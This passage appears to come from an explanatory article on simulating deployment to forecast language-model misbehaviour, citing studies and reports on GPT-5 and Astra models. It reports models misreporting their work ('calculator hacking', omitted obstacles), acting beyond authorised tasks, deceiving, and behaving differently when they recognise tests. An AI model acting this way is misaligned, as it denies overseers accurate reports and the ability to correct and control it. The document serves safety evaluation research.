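2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a model judge to count the known kinds.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

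The fourth step makes the test result a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they committed to predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use.

When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, covered only some of these behaviours. On those, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

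The predicted rates were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who compared such a low prediction with an earlier model's real rate could have mistaken the error for a successful repair.

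To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with what it had done in them. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer can make the same check before releasing a repair by running the original model on its own past conversations. Any systematic difference comes from the test, since the model is the same. Comparing the original and repaired models in the same simulation also cancels errors that affect both equally.

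Deployment simulation also gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. On all three measures of test recognition, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

### Agents and rare failures

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of tool calls, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. A model then tried to tell the real records from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the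 simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on this kind of simulation.

Outside researchers do not have access to such records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on these older conversations correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to confirm that a single repair worked.

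Even a sample of recent conversations can miss failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, though importance sampling could help. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it tested only one reply at a time. If a repair makes a model more useful, people may use it for work that no earlier conversation contains.

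Real incidents can supply some of the rare cases. OpenAI's account of safeguards for models that work for long periods describes building adversarial tests from observed failures, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own claim, and better test results alone would not have established that behaviour in use had become safer.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

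In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

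A bad test result is often more informative than a good one. If a model recognises some of the tests and behaves better in them, its behaviour in use will be worse than the tests show. A model might also behave worse in tests than in use, because it treats an artificial scenario as a game.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation shows that the new model left obstacles out of its reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Its test results are therefore harder to compare with those of earlier versions, because a lower violation rate could partly reflect better recognition of the tests.
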